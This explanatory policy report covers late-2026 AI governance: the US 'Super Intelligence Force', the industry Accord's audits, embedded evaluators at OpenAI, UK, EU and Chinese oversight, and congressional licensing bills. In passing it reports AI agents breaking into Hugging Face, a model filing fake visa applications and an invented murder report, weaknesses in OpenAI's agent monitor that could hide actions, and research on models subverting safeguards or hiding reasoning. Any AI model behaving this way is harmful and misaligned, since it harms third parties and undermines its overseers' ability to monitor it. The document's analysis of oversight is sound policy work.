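The renaming was a response to public hostility towards AI. The same article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI. That hostility may also explain why a president who opposes AI regulation wanted the companies to sign.

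### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Riley 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks are outside advisers.

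The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. It will also recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. Under its charter, it must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton has publicly rejected the coordinated slowdown of AI development that Amodei proposed in September.

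Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies disclose and oversees their auditors. He therefore knows more than most officials about the kind of supervision the Accord describes, though he has never worked in the technology industry.

Some of the people around him have interests in the companies they supervise. Michael and Hegseth are on the Pentagon's side of its lawsuit with Anthropic, a signatory. Huang, whose company also signed, advises the president on AI. No report suggests that either connection has affected how the Force treats a company, but without published rules the Force has little to cite in its defense if a signatory complains of bias.

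### Whether companies must report incidents

The Accord's four layers include no promise to report incidents to the government. On 10 October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the Force told AI developers to notify the government of security breaches at once and to repair the damage. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Force called this a national security duty rather than an option, and warned that it wouldn't tolerate late reports. The Force also expects companies to compensate people they have harmed and to cooperate with federal and state police.

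The statement appears to have no legal force of its own. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* calls it the industry's first binding instruction but names no law behind it. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, notes that the Force didn't specify how it would check compliance or punish companies that didn't report. Officials need authority from Congress to impose a duty on private companies, and a presidential task force can't create it with a press statement. Clayton seemed to treat the matter as open a week later, when he used the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

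The demand carries more weight for Anthropic, because Commerce can bring back the June export controls if the company breaks its promise to report security risks. Anthropic could therefore lose its foreign customers if it fails to report an incident. Other developers have signed no such terms, though they know about the controls imposed on Anthropic.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to do so. But the Act's definition of such an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably doesn't cover a batch of fake visa applications.

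A federal rule would need to specify when the reporting deadline starts to run. TRT Haber writes that Anthropic took more than two months to tell the police about the invented murder. RMF24 writes that the company detected its incidents only in late September. If RMF24 is right, most of the delay came from the company's failure to notice the incidents, and a 24-hour deadline starting at discovery wouldn't have shortened it. Better monitoring would have, so the Accord's controls matter even to people who care mainly about reporting.

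The threat of punishment can also discourage reports. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and now faces a class action over it as well as California's suit. To avoid this, the American aviation regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a scheme run by NASA. Developers would probably report more under a similar arrangement. Victims would object if it also protected companies from paying for the damage, so any waiver should cover fines but not compensation. Clayton has taken a firm line on compensation, saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible".

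### What an audit could establish

Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. If a company intends to review one in ten of its agents' actions and its software does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, although the company never looks at the other nine. To object, the auditor would need a standard for how much monitoring is enough.

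The companies will write those standards themselves. Each signatory must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it may have very little to assess at first. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to work out best practices. Two of them could therefore pass their audits with very different controls.

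Officials have some reason to wait before writing a standard, because nobody has much experience of controlling thousands of agents at once and a standard written in 2026 might be obsolete within a year. But without one, the first audits won't show which company is more careful, and customers or officials who compare them will be misled.

Under the White House's December statement, the companies hire the auditors and presumably pay them too. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but after the Enron scandal Congress put independent directors in charge of hiring those accountants and created a public board to inspect their work. The Accord has an equivalent of the independent directors but not of the public board. An AI auditor may also have a stronger reason to be lenient than an accountant does, because it needs the company's permission to see anything, and annoying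 one developer could make others reluctant to let it in.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest thing to an Accord audit so far is embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside a developer and examine its internal systems. Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

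OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each placed one researcher at the company, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

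Two outsiders found serious flaws in three weeks, and could do so only because OpenAI let them see its code and talk to some of its engineers. That result bears on one of Trump's arguments for self-policing, that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of the programme. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. OpenAI wrote that the programme also supports its commitments under the Accord. Since the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", the company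 could argue that it met the December hiring deadline six weeks early. However, four studies of particular questions don't amount to an audit of all its controls.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms in enough detail to compare them with the summer pilot.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One researcher each, for three weeks | Six people, for four months |
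| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
| Published | A broad summary; OpenAI kept the full 61-page report | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

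The rules on publication have improved, and Apollo has committed to testing four specific claims, including that models haven't tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Outsiders can look for evidence against a claim like that more easily than against a promise of "robust" controls. The fourth claim, that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable, looks the hardest to establish, given reports that some advanced models hide their reasoning.

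OpenAI gives its assessors less access than Altman promised. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them at all. She said none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

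Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. This is a fair protection against gossip, and if OpenAI refused to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal, which gives Apollo some leverage.

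OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers also have reason to worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, but the summer pilot dealt with that by keeping researchers on company devices in company offices, and the same precautions could cover access to Slack.

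Anthropic's pledge is stronger than what OpenAI has delivered, but it is harder to judge. The published accounts of OpenAI's programme mention the pledge but don't name Anthropic's evaluators or give the terms they work under. In early December thezvi reported that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, which described steps Anthropic had taken on its own and the five things he wants in a law. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could follow up a remark made in a corridor without asking permission. Outsiders would need to see the contract to know whether Anthropic's evaluators can do this.

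### Who reads the report

Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers provides for sending the report to the government or the public, so the administration, which set the deadlines, may never see what the auditors find. OpenAI's assessors will publish because their agreements provide for it, but another signatory could hire an auditor who reports only to its directors.

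A company will show an auditor more if the report stays private, and its directors can order repairs faster than any regulator. But those at risk from a badly controlled agent are often outside the company, as Hugging Face was, and the directors answer mainly to shareholders. The Force could ask each signatory for a short public statement of what the auditor examined, what it couldn't see and whether the company has fixed the problems the auditor found, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

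Clayton will probably have to advise Trump before any such evidence exists. His report is due about a day after the companies' minimum standards.

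## Britain, the European Union and China

A government outside the United States that wants a role in a launch usually has to deal with both the developer and the US government. Britain examines models by agreement with the companies. The European Union can by law question and fine companies that sell models in Europe, and remove those models from the market. China does not let a public AI service open until regulators have accepted its paperwork and test results.

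| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold on the developer | None | The AI Act, for models on the EU market | Filing rules, for services open to the public in mainland China |
| When officials act | Before release, if the company agrees | Mostly after release | Before a public service opens |
| If the developer refuses | They can test the public version and publish what they find | They can fine the company and take the model off the EU market | They can keep the service closed or block it |
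| If Washington refuses | They can lobby | They can't make the company supply the model | They still have Chinese models |

### Britain's loss and recovery of access

Until September 2026, UK AISI had some of the best access of any government tester. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that it had been "one of only a handful of organisations" to get access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the companies gave this access voluntarily and that only legislation could make it compulsory.

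The first sign of trouble was the American-only release of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in the announcement that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete confirmed that UK AISI hadn't received the model, but said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

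On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American testers had seen them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It isn't certain that the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision, because Anthropic kept that model from everyone abroad, a much wider restriction than the one Politico described.

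The American official's reason was that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense for a model that finds flaws in common software, because every additional holder could leak it. But UK AISI is a small risk compared with the dozens of companies that had earlier versions of Mythos. Its testers had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which American officials would surely want to know about.

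Testing after the Americans would hurt Britain most when a launch is quick. If American officials take their full 30 days before trusted partners get a model, and the public gets it three weeks later, British testers still have three weeks. If the company releases the model to the public straight after the American review, British testers have no time to test it first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes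 the change to Narayan's own lobbying.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap was longer for Anthropic's models, since Mythos 5.1 had already come out without a British test. Outsiders can't date it exactly, partly because ministers don't discuss access. Narayan spoke of having "retained" access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss. When a member of Parliament asked Narayan in January whether the institute received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, he replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

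Asked in October how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation, NDTV Profit reported. His caution was justified, because neither government has published the terms, and it isn't clear whether British testers now get a model at the same time as the Americans or only before the public does.

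UK AISI has kept its access to models since then, as far as outsiders can see. It has tested Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it plans to run its hardest hacking test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

#### What Britain could do about a second refusal

Parliament could require any developer that sells a model in Britain to let UK AISI test it first. That would help when a developer is reluctant to allow testing, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't selling the model in Britain, and no British law can make an American company export a model that its own government wants to keep in the country. A strict law might also lead companies to launch later in Britain than elsewhere, which would leave British defenders worse off.

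Britain can instead make its testers more useful. On 24 October the government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Funding doesn't secure access directly, but a developer gains more from a tester that finds real faults, and Washington has less reason to cut off an ally whose results it uses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for British testing firms, which the national accreditation body could then certify, and that it research how to verify what AI developers and their agents are doing. Other national institutes, including the American one, already use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

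Without needing anyone's permission, UK AISI can examine any open-weight model as soon as the developer publishes it, and any hosted model once the public can use it, though by then the safeguards are on and the developer has already decided to release it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a firmer agreement on AI from the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The agreement's principles would include independent verification of development, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported on 30 November. He cited a letter in which UK AISI warned him that there was "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Such an agreement could make Britain's access obligatory rather than a favour. It would need President Trump's signature, but in September he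 dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### What the European Union requires before a launch

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A company must meet them when it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Giving a model to a single German security firm during a staged release could therefore trigger these duties.

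Every developer must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-weight developers can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models now far exceed. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model during its training. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report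 serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they launch it. The report gives the test results and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign but must meet the same legal duties in some other way.

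The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before launching a model. The developer assesses its own model and can launch it on the day it files its report, without waiting for a reply. By contrast, a company may not sell a new medicine in Europe until the authorities have examined the evidence and authorised it. Officials who find an AI developer's report unconvincing may have to question it after the model is already on sale.

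### What the Commission can do afterwards

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can take four steps, which usually get more severe as a case goes on.

1. It can demand documents and information under Article 91.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can use independent experts and ask for access through the company's software interface or to the source code. A scientific panel of 60 experts can prompt such an evaluation by sending an alert.
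3. Under Article 93 it can ask the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can offer commitments first, and the Commission can make them binding.
4. Under Article 101 it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with €200 million. A company risks a fine for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers, keeping evaluators out or ignoring a request under Article 93, which makes the Act's word "request" misleading. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

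This puts European officials in a stronger position than the American officials who phoned OpenAI about GPT-5.6. The law sets out the power they are using, and a company knows in advance what penalties it may face for refusing and where it can appeal. The European procedure is also slower. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline in an afternoon, while a Commission case would normally start with a letter and a deadline for replying.

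#### The first letters

The AI Office wrote to developers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems to be the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed the letters.

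The Commission sent two sets of letters. The first asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It hasn't named the recipients, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

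In September journalists asked the Commission what it could do about OpenAI's runaway agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. American companies have some reason to take this seriously, since the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different digital law.

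On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, because it thought the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The first set of letters, from August, covered the same subjects, so the October report probably describes the same step and not an escalation. The accounts up to early December mention no formal evaluation, fine or withdrawal.

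#### Models that nobody has released

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those break-ins. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a company could run a dangerous model internally for a year without having any obligations to the EU under the Act.

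The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act tells developers to assess risks that may come from developing a systemic-risk model as well as from selling it, and that its own 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. This argument is strongest if the agents ran on a further-trained version of a model that Europeans could already buy. If OpenAI had trained a new model and had not sold it, Huxiu's reading looks better. The Commission could still ask about the model's past once the company put it on sale, but the harm from internal use would already have happened.

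It isn't clear whether any EU body had early access to the Mythos models. Nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release. On earlier versions, the Commission told reporters in September that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but wouldn't say which versions were available in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was still building the secure environments in which its staff could test the most advanced models, so even an early copy of Mythos might have been of limited use. Britain, which has no comparable law, was well ahead of the Commission in practical testing.

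### China's filing and security assessment

China mainly regulates the services people use, and regulates models only as part of those services. The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt.

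Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, officials apply this phrase to almost any public chatbot. A company with its own model usually goes through four steps.

1. The company tests its model and training data against the official standard, or hires a firm to do so, and writes a security assessment report.
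2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the model and pass the case to the national office.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list. The company must show users the model's name and filing number.

A company that builds an app on a model already on the list can use a shorter procedure, called registration, with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing and 105 apps had registered.

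The full Chinese procedure is called *bei'an*, meaning putting something on record, which in Chinese law is normally a lighter requirement than a licence. Here it works much like a licence, because a service can't lawfully open to the public if officials decline to list it. Of the three systems, China's comes closest to state licensing.

#### What officials examine

A technical document from February 2024 sets out the tests in unusual detail. A national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, assessors take at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and it must answer at least 90% of them acceptably.

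In another pair of tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The questions cover 31 risks. Eight fall under "core socialist values", such as content that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. The others include discrimination, breaches of business secrets, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The 2024 document also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks.

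A chatbot's presence on the CAC's list is therefore decent evidence that it avoids forbidden political subjects, but weak evidence about its hacking ability. The American review, by contrast, measures hacking ability and does not assess a model's politics, at least under the terms of the June executive order.

The main legal change in 2026 was an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January. The amendment adds the law's first mention of AI and commits the state to stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It doesn't add an approval step for frontier models, so developers still follow the 2023 procedure.

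#### Refusal, and models that leave the country

A Chinese company can't realistically refuse, since officials can suspend its service. If a foreign service ignores the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have others take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. This power has mattered little for the leading American chatbots, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. For the same reason, an American export ban wouldn't take away anything Chinese users officially had. Having its own developers protects China from American restrictions better than any rule could.

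The rules leave a gap that matters more to foreigners than to the CAC. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights on a foreign website, without opening a service at home, seems to fall outside the 2023 measures. People in other countries can download a model that no Chinese official has examined. Even if the company has also filed a chatbot at home, foreign users get the weights without the keyword lists and filters that helped the chatbot pass.

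### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an American company gives a new hosted model to the US government on 1 March. Officials test its hacking ability for 30 days and raise no objection, and the company launches it worldwide in April. The company sends the AI Office the report that the code of practice calls for. AI Office staff who read it think the company hasn't properly tested whether the model helps novices to make a virus.

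The American result doesn't settle the matter in the EU, because the company has no certificate to show and the June order's benchmark doesn't cover biology. The AI Office asks for the missing tests, finds the company's response inadequate and evaluates the model itself. If it has a serious and well-supported concern, it can ask the company to add a filter or withdraw the model from the EU. The company can comply, go to court, or block European users while it disputes the request.

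Withdrawing a model from the EU market would only partly protect Europeans. A criminal in Ohio could still use it to help make a virus that spread to Europe. European laboratories and hospitals would also lose any benefits they got from the model. If the model were open-weight, a withdrawal would achieve even less, because copies would stay in circulation.

Washington might also retaliate. In September 2025 Trump threatened trade measures after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, so European officials know that acting against an American model could hurt exporters of cars or wine. That might make them hesitate in a doubtful case. Fear of retaliation would be a poor reason to leave a plainly dangerous model on sale, and the Act doesn't list it as a reason.

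In the reverse case, the AI Office is satisfied with a model but American officials think it unsafe. The June controls on Anthropic's models came close to this. Users in Britain and the EU lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and no European government had a say. The AI Act lets regulators remove a model from the European market but not force a company to offer one there. Nor can they fine a company for stopping sales in Europe on its own government's orders, because that doesn't break the Act.

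The stricter government gets its way in both cases. Brussels can remove an American model from the EU's 27 countries, while Washington can remove it worldwide, because the company, its staff and usually its servers are within reach of American law.

The US government would have less control over a model from a European developer. If Mistral, the French company, released a model that worried American officials, the Commerce Department could try to use its controls on American chips and software, and federal agencies could refuse to buy the model. But Mistral could keep serving European customers from European servers. American officials would have to ask the European Commission to act, and it could do so only if it found a breach of the AI Act or a risk within the EU.

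## Bills that would require approval before release

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model, and the review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. By early December, members of Congress had put forward four main proposals that would give officials a legal say over releases, though only one would require a full licence.

### The parts of a licence

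A law creates a licence when it forbids a company from doing something until an agency agrees. The strictness of a licence for AI models would depend on the answers to six questions.

1. Which models need permission, and when? The law could apply when the public gets the model, when the first trusted partner gets it, or when the developer's own staff start using it.
2. Who tests the model? The testers could be government employees or private firms that the government has approved.
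3. What standard must the model meet? Congress can write one, leave it to an agency, or let each company write its own.
4. How long may the review take?
5. What happens if the agency is late?
6. How can a company appeal against a refusal?

If an agency is late in reviewing a product, the law can let the company go ahead or make it wait, and that choice can matter more than the length of the review. American drug law does both. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

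Congress could also give officials only the power to block a launch. A company could then launch unless they stopped it. Officials would have to spot the danger in time and usually show that it was real, whereas under a licence the company has to satisfy them before it can launch.

### Four proposals

Proposals to license AI predate the alarm over Mythos. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under an Energy Department testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

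Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider search than the June order's benchmark for hacking. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

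The same duty would apply again after a "substantial modification", a term the Commerce Department would have to define carefully when it wrote the detailed rules. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June by adding a filter. If such a repair counted as a substantial modification, the safer version might have to wait for a new review while people kept using the unrepaired one.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private "independent verification organizations" would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime that in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. That overstates how far the administration goes, since there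 is no public record of officials telling a developer not to release a model under the August framework.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including deployment only to a company's own staff, which the June order does not cover. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models did unintended things to third parties, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

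Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The name stands for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The July text would have private assessors examine the largest developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three they compare because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would still let the government block dangerous models.

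| | American AI Security Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Trahan (D) |
| Who tests | The NSA | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private organisations |
| Hold over a release | The company waits for the review and generally makes the changes the NSA recommends | The company needs approval | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The government can block dangerous models |
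| Position on 4 December 2026 | Before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence | Introduced in the Senate the day before | Discussion draft, published on 2 December | Revised text published; Obernolte isn't formally on it |

All four bills have little time left, because any that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the original FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Beyer's office was still asking experts for comments on the SAFE AI Act in late November.

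The next Congress looks friendlier to these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. But Trump could veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted for one, it would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain for this reason. Support for two of the bills from Lawler and Maloy, both Republicans, therefore matters beyond their own votes.

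### Who tests, and against what

Gottheimer wants government testers because, he says, private organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. Choosing the NSA creates a conflict of interest, since the agency may want the models it reviews for its own hacking operations. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by giving the job to evaluators under the Commerce Department.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the July FRONTIER Act partly because the market in private assessors would take years to develop. The opinion newsletter amuse on X warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that only a handful of firms would qualify as assessors, and that the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. To monitor this risk, the July bill would require Congress's auditors to check every year whether the market has enough capacity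 and independence.

There may be little need for a market of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds to OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules, which also assumes private assessors. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This is persuasive for the next few years, when the same scarce experts would do the work under either system. But a government tester would need enough funding for the job, and CAISI's budget is small.

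The bills differ more in their standards than in who does the testing. Under the American AI Security Act, the standard is in effect whatever the NSA recommends after examining the model, so a company couldn't read it in advance. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each large developer would write its own safety plan, and an assessor would judge whether following it would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A company with a modest plan might pass if its assessor were lenient about what is acceptable.

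The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a thousand criminals each used a model to steal $2 million in unrelated frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the $1 billion threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June draft left out the "single incident" condition, which state laws contain.

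Size thresholds also determine who faces these duties. The July FRONTIER Act would require a licensed assessor only for "very large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A heavily funded new company with little revenue would be exempt, even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the country. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would cover that company, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied.

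### Limits on the pace of development

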